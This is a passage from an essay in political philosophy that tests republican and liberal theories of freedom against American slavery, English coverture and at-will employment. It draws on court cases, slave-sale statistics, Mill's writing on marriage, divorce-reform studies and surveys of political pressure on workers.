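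Judge Thomas Ruffin, who wrote the opinion, reversed the conviction. He held that a hirer stands in the owner's place for as long as the hiring lasts. Then he asked whether an owner could be guilty of a crime for beating his own slave, and observed that nobody in the state had ever been prosecuted for it. Counsel had compared the master to a parent, a tutor or the master of an apprentice, all of whom the law allowed to use only moderate force. Ruffin rejected the comparison outright. A parent's authority exists for the happiness of a child who will grow up to be free. Slavery exists for "the profit of the master, his security and the public safety", and no argument could convince a slave that he laboured for his own good. Only "uncontrolled authority over the body" would make him obey, so the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect". (Pettit chose the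 same word, "uncontrolled", when he revised his definition of domination in 2012.)

Ruffin said that he felt the harshness of this as deeply as any man, and that everyone must reject it as a moral principle. He was one of the largest planters in two counties, according to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of North Carolina. NCpedia's *State v. John Mann* reports that Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, respected his candour. His candour is useful here because he had every reason to accept the comparison with a father if he could have made it work in law.

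He nevertheless ended hopefully, writing that the courts had less and less need to step in because slaves were already protected by several statutes, "the private interest of the owner", the benevolence of people "born and bred together", and the community's disgust at a cruel master. By Pettit's standard, the statutes and the community's disgust could be genuine checks, but the owner's interest and benevolence could not.

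Ruffin's opinion also gives reasons to doubt the checks on masters. He says that a master provoked to vengeance usually escapes punishment because he acts in private, and neighbours cannot despise a man for abuse they never hear about. He also says the slave must learn that "there is no appeal from his master", so a slave could not make the abuse known by going to court. The ruling left in force the statutes that limited a master's dominion, but none of them covered the shooting of Lydia.

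Lydia's case also fell outside the argument from interest. Mann had hired her for a year, so he was the kind of temporary holder whom Hammond later conceded to be dangerous. He might have owed Jones compensation if he had permanently reduced Lydia's value, but that rule protected Jones's property, not Lydia. According to ANCHOR, an educational site on North Carolina history, Ruffin gave an owner's absolute power to a poor man whom slaveholders would not have thought worthy of it.

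### Kind owners who died or owed money

Two of the best-known writers to escape slavery had lived under kind owners. In his *Narrative* (1845), Frederick Douglass writes that Sophia Auld, his mistress in Baltimore, had never controlled a slave before him. She treated him warmly and began teaching him to read, but stopped when her husband told her that reading would spoil him as a slave. In time she became stricter than her husband about keeping him from reading. Douglass blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power", and "irresponsible" was the word Hammond objected to that year. While Douglass was living with the Aulds, his legal owner died without a will. Douglass, still a child, had to go back to the countryside so that the heirs could value him alongside the horses and pigs and divide the estate.

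Harriet Jacobs's *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) describes an owner who stayed kind. While she lived, Jacobs's mistress kept her promise to Jacobs's dying mother that the children would never suffer for anything, and she taught Jacobs to read and spell. Jacobs was nearly twelve when her mistress died, and her friends expected the will to free her. Instead, it left her to the mistress's five-year-old niece, whose father sexually harassed Jacobs for years. Jacobs wrote that she tried to think of the bequest with less bitterness, and that she blessed her mistress's memory for teaching her to read.

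Thomas Jefferson died in July 1826, leaving debts of $107,000. According to Monticello, the museum at his former plantation, he died believing that a public lottery would save the household and the enslaved workers from sale. His will freed five men, and he had recommended informal freedom for two other people. The lottery did not prevent the sale, and his executors advertised "130 valuable negroes" along with the furniture and livestock. Monticello counts nearly 100 people sold over five days in January 1827 and another 33 sold in Charlottesville two years later, but it does not know what happened to 55 of the 130. No sale records survive for another 70 people whom the executors advertised from Poplar Forest, Jefferson's other plantation.

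Jefferson's will freed five men, including the blacksmith Joseph Fossett, but delayed Fossett's freedom until July 1827. That January, the executors put his wife and children up for sale. His free relatives pooled and borrowed money but could afford only his wife, Edith, and the two youngest children. Four other children went to four different buyers. One of them, Peter, twice tried to run away before family friends bought him in 1850. He later said of Jefferson's death, "Then began our troubles." Nobody had enough money or goodwill to buy and free everyone, though the heirs did show some favour. A relative bought Peter Hemings, a cook and brewer, for one dollar, probably under an arrangement with Jefferson's grandson, and freed him.

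Andrew Davenport, who manages the oral history project at Monticello, says that Jefferson sold or gave away more than 400 people over his lifetime. But Jefferson's death did more damage than any decision he made the year he died, and it would have done as much if he had been a better master with the same debts. Lewis Clarke, who escaped from slavery, discussed the causes of broken families in his 1845 narrative, which Spartacus Educational's *Slave Families* reprints in part. He listed the death of a large owner and bankruptcy ahead of the hard-heartedness of slaveholders.

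The law discouraged executors from keeping enslaved families together. The legal historian Thomas Russell's *Articles Sell Best Singly* (1996) takes its title from another of Ruffin's opinions, *Cannon v. Jenkins* (1830). An administrator had sold four brothers together, the oldest perhaps eight and the youngest four-year-old twins, and the heirs complained that selling them separately would have raised more money. Ruffin let the sale stand because the price was high enough. He agreed that separating the boys would have been harsh, but wrote that an executor must do it if the estate's interest requires it, "for he is not to indulge his charities at the expense of others". An executor who sold a family together might therefore have to make up the difference in price himself. Ruffin wrote this opinion within about a year of *State v. Mann*, in which he had counted on the benevolence of owners.

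Only three of the fifteen slave states had laws against selling young children away from their mothers, and Russell finds large exceptions in two of those laws. In Alabama, a party to the case could have a child between five and ten sold separately by swearing that a joint sale would materially harm his interest.

### Counting the sales

Hammond called deliberate separations of families very rare, and wrote that "even at sheriff's sales they are always, if possible, sold in families". Russell's sale books come from South Carolina, Hammond's state, where courts conducted about half of all slave sales, mostly because of death or debt. Of the slaves whom the state's officials sold, 52 per cent were sold singly. Another 33 per cent were sold in what Russell calls family fragments, most often a mother with about two children and no father. The rest were sold in groups whose members may or may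 not have been related.

Selling someone singly did not always break up a family. A buyer might purchase a husband and then his wife, and some of the people on the auction block had already lost their relatives to earlier sales. People sold in groups could also be separated from relatives. Russell uses single sales to measure the risk of family separation, and estimates that this risk may have been nearly three times greater at court sales than at commercial ones. The historian Michael Tadman had thought court sales less disruptive than the slave trade, but Russell argues that he overlooked the judges' preference for selling people one at a time.

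Tadman's work is the main source on how common sale was. His doctoral thesis, *Speculators and Slaves in the Old South* (Tadman 1977), draws on traders' letters and account books, shipping manifests, census returns and probate records. He calculated that in each decade between 1820 and 1860, long-distance traders bought at least 6.25 per cent of the slaves in the exporting states, which included Virginia, Maryland, Kentucky and the Carolinas. He put local sales at a further 9.35 per cent, relying heavily on South Carolina's court sales in the 1850s. Because the trade took young adults most often, he worked out separate odds for each stage of life. For a child under ten in 1820 who lived until 1860, the chance of avoiding sale was at most 82.5 per cent in the first decade, then about 77, 84 and 87 per cent in the next three. Multiplied together, these come to 46 per cent, so the child had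 at least a 54 per cent chance of being sold at some point.

This multiplication assumes that a person sold in one decade was no more likely than anyone else to be sold in the next. If owners tended to sell the same people repeatedly, Tadman's figure for people sold at least once would be too high. However, he thought he had underestimated private local sales, which would make the figure too low.

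The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, using another historian's data from Maryland, calculated that 1.92 per cent of slaves were sold each year. They called this rate low and implied that it would not have disturbed slave life much. Tadman distrusted the Maryland data, but at that rate a slave would have about a 49 per cent chance of being sold at least once in 35 years, which is not far from his own result. The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about what a yearly rate of about 2 per cent meant to the slaves who lived under it. Tadman also calculated that the typical slave in the exporting states saw the master sell somebody to a trader about every six years.

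*Sales Proceeds of Commercial and Court Sales*, the third part of Russell's article, quotes Tadman's later conclusion that the long-distance trade ended about one in five marriages among slaves in the Upper South, and that the trade and other acts by masters together ended about one in three. The trade also separated about one in three children under fourteen from their parents. These figures are less certain than the sale rates, because a trader's ledger may list a woman without children and not show whether she had none or her owner had kept them. Fogel and Engerman saw sales of young women without children as a sign that traders preferred single women, but Tadman disagreed.

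Spartacus Educational gives a comparable figure for Mississippi, Tennessee and Louisiana. Masters had ended over 32 per cent of the 2,888 slave marriages in records examined by the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency set up to help former slaves. These states took in many people from the Upper South, so the records probably include marriages broken by the same trade and are not a fully independent check on Tadman. The number of people moved by traders is also open to revision, and the University of Iowa's *Economist's study reveals how badly family bonds were broken by slavery* (2013) describes a refined estimate. The number matters because traders were likely to buy young men away from their families, whereas a planter who migrated could take his whole workforce with him.

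Owners could break up families at these rates and still think of themselves as kind. Macmillan's *The Impact on Blacks*, part of a history textbook, suggests that many planters did this by noticing the marriages that lasted and overlooking the ones they had ended. They looked after the families of slaves they considered loyal, and told themselves that they sold only troublemakers.

### Genovese and his critics

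The historian Eugene Genovese took the planters' talk of duty seriously but did not believe that it made slavery benign. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), he argued that paternalism grew out of the need to discipline slaves and to justify exploiting them, but that slaves could also use it to make demands of their masters. A master who claimed to provide for his people in return for their labour had admitted that he owed them something. On that basis, slaves came to treat customary allowances, such as free Sundays, garden plots and limits on whipping, as entitlements, and they protested when a master or overseer withheld them. Genovese thought that this helped them defend their humanity but also drew them into accepting the master's authority.

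Genovese's critics have concentrated on the family. Genovese had written that many owners went to impressive lengths to keep families together, and that an impressive number took losses they could ill afford to do so. Herbert Gutman answered in 1976 that such remarks were no substitute for studying how sales, estate divisions and forced moves affected families. Tadman made that study and concluded that Genovese had "very seriously underestimated" the number of separations. He also thought that family was so central to slaves' values that they judged masters by how they treated families, and that people in constant danger of losing their children could not have believed in a web of mutual duties. Russell adds that the courts, whose role was to express Southern values, regularly sold relatives apart.

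The record of sales is strong evidence against any claim that masters generally kept the bargain. It is weaker evidence against Genovese's claim about the slaves, because people can insist on an obligation that they know the other side often breaks. Slaves who worked slowly or hid in the woods when an overseer cancelled a free Saturday penalized him for the decision, which on Pettit's account is a small external check. But this check worked only against someone who needed their daily cooperation, so it did not restrain an executor who was selling them the next week or a creditor who had never met them.

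### Reliable kindness

The Southern record is mostly evidence about how reliable masters' kindness was, and it suggests that slaves could not depend on it very far. Self-interest was supposed to make masters gentle, but it also gave them a reason to sell slaves when prices rose. A master's affection could not protect slaves after he died, and debts could lead him to sell them before then. A 54 per cent chance of sale over forty years is equivalent to about 1.9 per cent a year, nearly double the risk that the imagined kind master posed to his slave in the worked example. This figure excludes every danger except sale.

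None of this settles the dispute between republicans and liberals, because Carter and Kramer would also count the risk of sale as a loss of freedom. To test the republican claim, we would need a case in which the master keeps his power but is reliably kind.

In 1848 John Belton O'Neall, a South Carolina judge who had seen many court sales, suggested in a digest of the state's slave law that the legislature attach slaves to their owners' land, so that heirs and creditors could take them only along with the plantation. Failing that, he wanted judges to be able to order the sale of slaves in families. Russell calls the first proposal serfdom. The legislature's judiciary committee disapproved sharply, and the legislature did not adopt the proposal.

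If it had passed, many of the families in Tadman's figures would have stayed together, and a liberal would count that as a large gain in freedom. A republican could welcome it too, since it would have taken one power away from masters, who could not have regained it by changing their minds. But a master could still have whipped a slave, hired her out to a man like Mann, or refused to let her leave. Even a slave whose owner was as kind as Jacobs's mistress would have had no court to complain to if that kindness ended.

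## Wives and good husbands under coverture

English wives under coverture come closer than slaves to the case republicans need, because many of their husbands were reliably kind. John Stuart Mill strongly attacked the law of marriage in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), yet he admitted that many couples, probably most of those in the higher classes, lived as if they were equals. These husbands still held their legal powers, however well they behaved and whether or not they ever thought about them.

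### What marriage took from a wife

Lawyers called the wife's condition coverture because her husband's legal person covered hers. The jurist William Blackstone gave the classic summary in a chapter of his *Commentaries* (1765–69), which Richard Keyser excerpts in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture* (2020). When they marry, Blackstone writes, husband and wife become one person, and the woman's legal existence is suspended or merged into the man's.

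If someone injured a wife or damaged her property, she could sue only with her husband's agreement and in his name as well as her own. A deed she signed was void, or a court could set it aside. Her husband could not make a contract with her, because the law treated them as one person. The church courts could separate a couple for adultery or "intolerable ill temper", with alimony for the wife, but they ended a marriage only for flaws such as close kinship or impotence. Blackstone says that judges had come to doubt the husband's old right to beat his wife moderately, as he might a servant or a child. He adds that she could ask a court to bind him to keep the peace, but that the courts would still let him restrain her liberty for "gross misbehavior".

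Keyser warns that Blackstone was generalizing and that practice often differed. Mill, writing a century later, describes much the same law and adds details about money and children. Whatever a wife earned or inherited became her husband's. If she left him, she could not take her children or belongings, and he could seize what she earned afterwards. The children were legally his alone, and even after his death she was not their guardian unless he had named her in his will. A rich father could use a contract called a settlement to keep his daughter's inheritance out of her husband's control. But if the husband took the income from her by force as soon as she received it, he could not be punished or made to pay it back.

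Mill concludes that no slave is a slave "in so full a sense of the word" as a wife is. He argues that most slaves have some hours to themselves, and that a female slave in a Christian country has an acknowledged right to refuse her master sexually, while a wife has no such right. Harriet Jacobs's years of harassment by her master show how little that right protected enslaved women. Unlike a slave, an English widow also could not be sold to pay her husband's debts. Mill says that he is comparing legal positions and does not claim that wives were treated as badly as slaves.

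### Coverture as protection

Blackstone thought that a wife's legal disabilities were mostly "intended for her protection and benefit", and he could point to real benefits. Her husband had to pay the debts she brought into the marriage and provide her with necessaries. If she bought necessaries on credit, the shopkeeper could make him pay. The law excused her from some crimes if she had acted under his constraint. Before she could transfer land by the procedure called a fine, officials had to question her alone to make sure she was willing.

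The duty to provide necessaries was a better guarantee than anything slaveholders offered, since a court would enforce it against an unwilling husband. But the shopkeeper brought the suit. A wife could not sue her husband herself, even if no shopkeeper would give her credit, and she lost the support if she left to live with another man. The excuse for crimes and the private questioning existed because lawmakers assumed that a husband could force his wife to do things. These rules protected her from some results of his power but did not remove it.

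By Mill's time, defenders of the law relied more on the argument that in a family, as in a state, somebody must have the last word. Mill replies that business partners manage without a law that makes one of them, perhaps the eldest, absolute master. He grants that one person should settle everyday matters that cannot wait, but the same person need not settle all of them. The idea of separate money in a marriage also shocked some people. Mill favours shared property when the feeling behind it is shared, but dislikes an arrangement in which "what is mine is yours, but what is yours is not mine".

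### A husband who regrets his power

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Nora Helmer has secretly borrowed money to save her husband Torvald's health and forged her father's signature as guarantor. Torvald dotes on her until he learns of the forgery, when he tells her that she is unfit to raise their children. He forgives her minutes later, when the danger of exposure passes, but she leaves him that night.

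Pettit uses the couple in his argument with Kolodny but imagines a better Torvald, who is entirely goodwilled and may even regret the power the law gives him. Pettit thinks this goodwill answers Nora's complaint if she objects to subordination, that is, to ranking as Torvald's inferior, but not if she objects to domination. As with the slave's master, Pettit dismisses Kolodny's view too quickly, because Nora's gratitude for Torvald's restraint would itself be a mark of subordination. But spouses can get past gratitude more easily than master and slave can, and Kolodny thinks an inequality of power matters less when there is a deeper equality beneath it. His theory therefore gives a plausible account of Mill's happy couples, in which the wife has little or nothing to complain of in her husband.

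Mill was such a husband. When he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a protest against the powers he was about to acquire and promised never to use them. He said he would have given them up if he could have done so in a legally binding way. Under Blackstone's rule about contracts, a husband could not bind himself to his wife because the law did not treat her as a separate party.

Republicans have to say that Harriet Mill was dominated, which many readers will find hard to accept, but the claim has some merit. Mill's promise restrained only Mill. If he had gone bankrupt, his creditors could have claimed money that she had brought to the marriage unless a settlement protected it, just as Jefferson's creditors were able to override his intentions. The claim also doesn't accuse Mill of wrongdoing, because Harriet Mill's complaint was against Parliament. Pettit writes that domination always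 gives someone a complaint, but that there may be no offender to blame and the complaint may be against the state, which is in a position to put things right.

### Laws for bad husbands

Mill grants that there can be great happiness "under the absolute government of a good man", but argues that laws have to be adapted "not to good men, but to bad". In his day, the law gave absolute power to every man who married, without asking for evidence that he was fit to hold it, and a woman who chose badly could not choose again. If one husband in a hundred were a tyrant, a law giving this power to a million husbands would give it to ten thousand tyrants.

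This is an argument about risk, and a liberal who counts only interference as a loss of freedom can accept all of it. Mill strengthens it by claiming that power over a wife makes men worse. He thinks people keep their sulks and violence for those who cannot resist, so a man's good manners in company are poor evidence of how he behaves at home. Ian Carter's claim that people are more likely to be constrained when someone has power over them needs this kind of support.

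Whether Mill also has a republican argument depends on what he could still say if the state could test men perfectly and gave a husband's powers only to those who would never abuse them. His argument from bad husbands would then fail, but two objections would remain. He objects that under the existing law the husband may recall every concession "at his mere pleasure, and without any warning", and that freedom is not worth much "on so precarious a tenure". He also denies that influence makes up for lost freedom. A wife who learns to manage her husband gets favours but cannot assert a right, and Mill compares her to a sultan's favourite slave who has slaves of her own. Pettit makes a similar argument about flattering the doorkeeper.

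But "precarious" can mean either held at another person's pleasure or likely to be lost, and only the first is a republican complaint. Mill also says that such freedom isn't *worth* much, which is nearer to Boccacci's position than to Pettit's. And he says that the only object of reform is to make other couples like the happy ones. A republican could not say this, because the wives in the happy couples lack something too. Mill's book does contain republican passages, but its case rests mainly on risk and on the harm that power does to the character of those who hold it.

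### From the custody law to *R v Jackson*

Parliament and the courts took the husband's powers away one at a time. The Custody of Infants Act of 1839, which Mill calls Serjeant Talfourd's Act after its sponsor, let a mother who had not committed adultery ask the Court of Chancery for custody of her children under seven and for access to older ones. This limited the father's power, but the mother could still only ask a judge. The Married Women's Property Act of 1870, passed the year after Mill's book, let a wife keep her own wages. The much broader Act of 1882 let her hold property as if she were single, make contracts and sue in her own name. Wives did not have to petition for these later rights, so they depended on neither a husband's goodwill nor a judge's.

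The husband's power to confine his wife lasted until *R v Jackson* in 1891. Emily Jackson refused to live with her husband, Edmund, who got a court order for the "restitution of conjugal rights". Parliament had recently stopped the courts from imprisoning wives who disobeyed such orders. Edmund instead seized her and confined her to his house in Blackburn. Her family applied for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a captor to justify a detention before a court. Two judges refused it, but the Court of Appeal granted it the next day and, after a hearing, set her free.

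Edmund's defence was that he had been kind. According to Teresa Sutton, in *R v Jackson (1891)*, he claimed the right to keep his wife "not imprisoned, but confined", until she agreed to live with him. Victorian Calendar (2011), a history blog, quotes him as saying that she had "perfect liberty in his house", except to leave it. The Spectator's *One hundred years ago*, which reprints the magazine's 1891 report, says that he kept her locked up "though not ill-treated", and a newspaper article in the archive Papers Past says that she complained only about how rudely he had taken off her bonnet. His kindness is open to doubt, because he also had to deny threatening to wring her neck. The judges did not weigh his treatment of her against the confinement. Lord Esher, one of the three, said that if Edmund were right about the law, an English wife would be "the mere slave of her husband".

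Most liberals would agree with the judges, since confining a wife is interference however kind her husband is. The republican point concerns wives whom nobody had confined. Before March 1891 an English wife could not be sure that her husband had no right to confine her, and two other judges had just decided that he did have that right. After the March ruling, wives had a right to go out, including those whose husbands would never have considered stopping them.

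Emily remained married to Edmund. As Mill had complained, an English wife could not obtain a divorce for cruelty alone. Until 1991, the courts kept the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife.

### Is law enough?

Pettit holds that law is necessary and sufficient to protect people from domination by one another. He thinks it is necessary because, without it, the weak would depend on the goodwill of the strong wherever social norms did not restrain the strong. He thinks it is sufficient because being protected is part of being undominated. The right laws make people secure "just by being there", as antibodies make someone immune to a disease, even if nobody notices or appreciates them. Laws cannot end subordination in the same way, because they may leave feelings of superiority and fear intact.

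The history of coverture supports the claim that law is necessary. Some husbands behaved well all their lives, but even Mill could not give up his legal powers over his wife on his own.

The claim that law is sufficient is harder to assess, because it depends on what we include in "law". Emily Jackson's right not to be confined helped her because her relatives knew where she was and could pay lawyers. Mill predicted that penalties for wife-beating would do little while the victim had to go home with the man she accused, because nobody would prosecute or testify. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Winchilsea asked a month after Emily's release about reports that some magistrates would now stop making separation orders to protect wives. The Lord Chancellor doubted the reports, and Esher told the House that the ruling had no such effect. If the reports were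 true, though, some magistrates were responding to a decision that freed one wife by refusing to protect others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler failure, in which a man who rejects patriarchy may still dominate women because, for example, a court would take his testimony more seriously than theirs.

Pettit could reply that he does not mean laws that nobody enforces or that courts apply unequally. He counts the ability to use the courts, file for divorce and draw on welfare payments as part of citizens' protection. This reply saves the claim but makes it less informative, because the claim becomes that people are safe from domination once the law really protects them. The claim is still useful against the idea that feelings must change before anyone is free.

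Lack of money could also make a wife dependent on her husband. Mill observed that the spouse who brings in the income usually has more say, and that this inequality does not come from marriage law. He also thought that in families that lived on earnings, it was best for the husband to earn and the wife to manage the household. The Act of 1870 did little for a wife who followed this advice, because it protected wages and she had none. She could leave only if someone would support her, and until then she had good reason to defer to her husband. Pettit's welfare laws are meant for people in her position, but if officials could stop the payments at will, she would be subject to their power instead.

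Customs that shape what women want present a different problem. Hirschmann and Regier (2018), in *Mary Wollstonecraft, Social Constructivism, and the Idea of Freedom*, read Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century feminist, as showing how patriarchal societies lead women to desire their own subordination. They think republican readings of her miss this. Suppose a wife has her own income, a right to divorce and a reliable court, but defers to her husband because she grew up believing that wives should. On Pettit's test she is free, like the timid citizen who fears a harmless neighbour. Pettit is entitled to define domination so that her upbringing does not count, but a reformer who aimed only to end domination in that sense would leave her life much as it was.

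### The right to leave

A right to leave might protect wives even if they never used it. Mill explained part of the reason when he answered the claim that a husband's legal power helped couples to compromise, as the prospect of a trial encourages people to settle a dispute. He replied that this power was like a court that always decided for the husband. The wife had every reason to accept a compromise, while the husband had no reason, apart from his own good feeling, to offer one.

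Economists have since tested what happens when the law lets an unhappy spouse leave. American marriage law descended from coverture. According to the National Constitution Center, early American writers copied Blackstone's account into their treatises, and it passed from there into state law. Most of coverture had gone by the 1960s, but in most states a person who wanted a divorce still had to prove fault or get the other spouse's consent. In 1969 Governor Ronald Reagan signed a bill that introduced unilateral divorce, which one spouse can obtain alone, in California, and many states followed. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), Stevenson and Wolfers compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which made the change at different times, with 14 states that either already had unilateral divorce or never adopted it. They controlled for lasting differences between states and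 for nationwide changes from year to year.

Stevenson and Wolfers's strongest result concerns suicide, which they measured from death certificates between 1964 and 1996. Over the twenty years after a reform, the suicide rate among women averaged about 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, or four or five fewer deaths a year per million women, against a usual rate of 54. The effect was too small to detect for about six years, then grew to 16 per cent or more after nineteen. Before the reforms there was no sign of a difference between the two groups of states, and the fall was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, as one would expect if divorce law were the cause. They found no clear effect on men. When they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, the estimates for women became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

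The evidence on violence comes from household surveys in 1976 and 1985. The share of couples reporting violence by the husband fell by 1.7 percentage points in the states that had reformed and rose by 2.5 points in the others. Stevenson and Wolfers treat the whole gap of about 4.3 points, roughly a third of the usual rate, as the effect of the reforms. More than half of that gap comes from the rise in the other states, so the estimate relies on the assumption that violence would have risen in the reforming states too without the reforms. Most of the reforming states had also changed their laws before the first survey. The number of women killed by their husbands fell by about 10 per cent, but Stevenson and Wolfers warn that this decline may have begun before the reforms.

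The surveys covered only couples who were still together, so violence could have fallen because abused wives left or because husbands who feared divorce behaved better. Stevenson and Wolfers think both happened. Departures alone seem too few to explain the fall, since more than a tenth of couples reported violence but the reforms reduced the married share of the population by only 1 or 2 per cent over a decade. The divorce rate rose only briefly, but suicide kept falling. Stevenson and Wolfers allow that people may have chosen their spouses better too, which would also explain why the effect grew slowly.

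If the threat of divorce did restrain husbands, a wife's power to leave protected her even when she didn't use it, much as a master's unused power can constrain a slave. That fits the republican view, but a liberal can cite the same evidence, since every outcome in the study is a harm that became less common. The study cannot show what the reforms did for a woman whose husband would never have hurt her. Unilateral divorce also allowed a wife who left without her husband's consent to remarry and claim a share of the couple's assets, which the old rules had not. The study therefore does not measure how much the right to leave would, by itself, have helped a woman who, like Nora, left with nothing.

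## Employees who can be dismissed at will

Most workers can leave a bad employer more easily than a Victorian wife could leave her husband. But under the usual rule in the United States, employment at will, a private employer can also dismiss a worker for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. Federal law forbids dismissal for race, sex or union activity, among other things. The First Amendment restrains only the government, however, and many states let private employers dismiss workers for their political opinions.

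The letter-writer in Pettit's example is in an ordinary legal position. Her employer could sack her for speaking out, but he lets his staff say what they like at election time. Republicans and liberals disagree about whether she is free, but both assume that she writes the letter. An older strand of republican thought predicts that many people in her position will write a more cautious letter or none at all.

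### Flattery and silence under a master

The Roman historian Tacitus, who had been a senator under the emperor Domitian, describes in the *Annals* how senators behaved when one man could ruin any of them. When Tiberius became emperor in AD 14, Tacitus writes, consuls, senators and knights rushed into servitude, and the most distinguished were the most insincere. Tiberius spoke obscurely, and the senators' one fear was seeming to understand him. When he announced at a treason trial that he would cast his own vote openly, Gnaeus Piso asked whether he would vote first or last. If Tiberius voted first, Piso could follow him, but if he voted last, Piso feared disagreeing by mistake. Tacitus counts the question as a last trace of liberty, since Piso had said aloud what the others were working out in silence. Tiberius despised the senators' flattery, and Tacitus reports that he used to mutter, as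 he left the Senate, that these were men ready to be slaves.

Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), takes from Tacitus and other Roman historians the view that servitude makes people servile. He has also argued that people who know they depend on someone's goodwill lose some freedom of action even if they are never threatened, because they learn to avoid whatever might displease that person. This self-censorship requires people to know that they are dependent, whereas for Pettit someone can be dominated without knowing it.

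Mary Wollstonecraft made a similar argument about women in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). As long as wives depend absolutely on their husbands, she writes, they will be "cunning, mean, and selfish". She thought dependence did the same to men, and one of her examples, a poor curate, is close to an employee. He must treat the opinions of his rector or patron with obsequious respect if he wants to rise in the Church, and she contrasts his servile walk with a bishop's courtly bearing. Tacitus's senators mostly knew they were pretending, but Wollstonecraft feared that a lifetime of dependence would also damage people's judgement, so that they might keep deferring when they no longer had to.

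The same process can happen in an office, although an employer can only stop paying someone, whereas a Roman emperor could have a senator killed. Both writers were also moralists who generalized from people they disapproved of.

### From not knowing to not speaking

An employee knows that her employer can dismiss her at will, but not what would provoke him to do it, and he may not know either. She looks for clues in the jokes he makes, the people he promotes, and what happened to the last person who complained. She could lose her job by guessing wrong and would gain little by guessing right, so she avoids subjects he might mind as well as those he certainly would. Her colleagues do the same, so nobody sees how he would have reacted and their mistaken guesses go uncorrected. Even an employer who would have enjoyed a critical letter in the newspaper may never find out that his staff were afraid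 to write one.

Even a small risk of dismissal can be enough to silence her. As a rough calculation, suppose that writing the letter is worth a day's pay to her, and that if dismissed she would need six months, or about 125 working days, to find an equally good job. She should then keep quiet if she thinks the chance of dismissal is above 1 in 125, or 0.8 per cent. If she could find an equally good job in two weeks, or ten working days, she should keep quiet only if she thinks the chance is above 10 per cent.

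A small chance of a large loss is enough to explain her silence without the republican idea of unused power. But this account also raises a problem for liberals. Ian Carter measures her freedom by how likely her employer is to punish her, and that likelihood may be much lower than she fears. If he would never have sacked anyone over politics, she was free on Carter's measure to write the letter, and she kept quiet because she overestimated the risk. A republican can add that she had no way to check.

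### The firm as a government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that a firm is a kind of government. She defines a government as any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and back them with penalties. It is private if the people who take the orders have no standing to ask how their superiors make decisions or to have their own interests counted. She thinks most American workplaces are private governments, with a few exceptions such as those with strong unions. Her examples include shops that search their staff at the end of a shift, on the workers' own time, and poultry plants that refuse workers toilet breaks. Employers can also have authority over what workers say and do at home.

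Economists explain the authority of managers by noting that no contract can list every task in advance, so somebody has to direct the work as it comes up. Anderson accepts that this explains why firms need managers, but replies that it does not explain why managers should be unaccountable to the people they manage, or have any say over an employee's letters to the newspaper.

In a 2006 article, *Freedom in the Market*, Pettit had already suggested what might limit this power. He argued that in a well-functioning labour market without great differences in bargaining power, nobody depends on any particular employer, because a worker whose employer treats her badly can find another. In the calculation above, such a market reduces the loss from dismissal. If a dismissed worker could find an equally good job the next morning, dismissal would be one of the trivial penalties that Pettit's eyeball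 test ignores. Taylor's *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets instead of merely accepting them.

Anderson compares the argument from exit to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. This is a little unfair, since changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries. But under these rules, a worker who leaves one employer will normally find that the next has the same power. She also has more to lose by moving as she builds up seniority, and moving is even harder if her visa is tied to her job or her contract forbids her to work for a competitor.

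The American divorce reforms seem to have restrained some husbands, who had a lot to lose if their wives left, but a firm with a thousand employees loses little when one of them resigns. A bad reputation among people it wants to hire would hurt it more, and that risk probably discourages treatment that most workers would resent. The risk gives less protection to an employee with an unpopular opinion, because other workers may not mind if she is dismissed.

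Some critics think that workers would be dominated even if they could easily leave their jobs. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers who can leave a particular firm, and even workers whose basic income would let them give up employment altogether. Others base their case on the claim that workers have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour. Alexander Bryan, in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, thinks this claim is important but that republicans have not made clear what it means.

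In his 2026 paper, Pettit calls for employment law, the right to organize a strike, and welfare payments, rather than relying on the market alone. Anderson puts more weight on giving workers a voice in how their firms are run, as in Germany, where employees of large companies elect some members of the supervisory board. A rule against dismissal without good cause, enforced by a tribunal, would do more for the letter-writer than a vote or a second job offer, because a majority of her colleagues might vote against her and she might like the job she has.

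### What American employers ask of their workers

In ZNetwork's *Employer political coercion a growing threat*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez describes his nationally representative survey of American workers, from April 2015, about political pressure from their employers. Of the employees who answered, 11 per cent had heard from their employer only about registering and voting, and 13 per cent had heard about particular issues or candidates. About 7 per cent reported messages that made them uncomfortable or that threatened lost jobs, changes to hours and wages, or plant closures. That figure overstates how common threats were, because it includes messages that only made employees uncomfortable.

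Fear seems to be more widespread. In his later book, *Politics at Work* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez reports that nearly a third of workers worried about political retaliation by employers, and one in six had seen it at their own jobs. Workers who feared losing their jobs were also much more likely to say they had done what their employers asked. He had predicted this in an earlier research poster, *Office Politics*, arguing that workers with less bargaining power would comply more. The pattern fits the calculation above, in which the expected loss matters more than any explicit threat, but it does not prove that fear causes compliance, since managers may press harder in the workplaces where jobs are least secure.

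The surveys also give a reason to doubt that workers use exit to protect their opinions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports a survey of more than 1,200 workers from before the Covid pandemic. It found that most workers do not choose a workplace for the politics of its managers or staff, and that over 60 per cent work alongside people who do not share their political affiliation. A worker with unusual views is therefore unlikely to have picked an employer who shares them.

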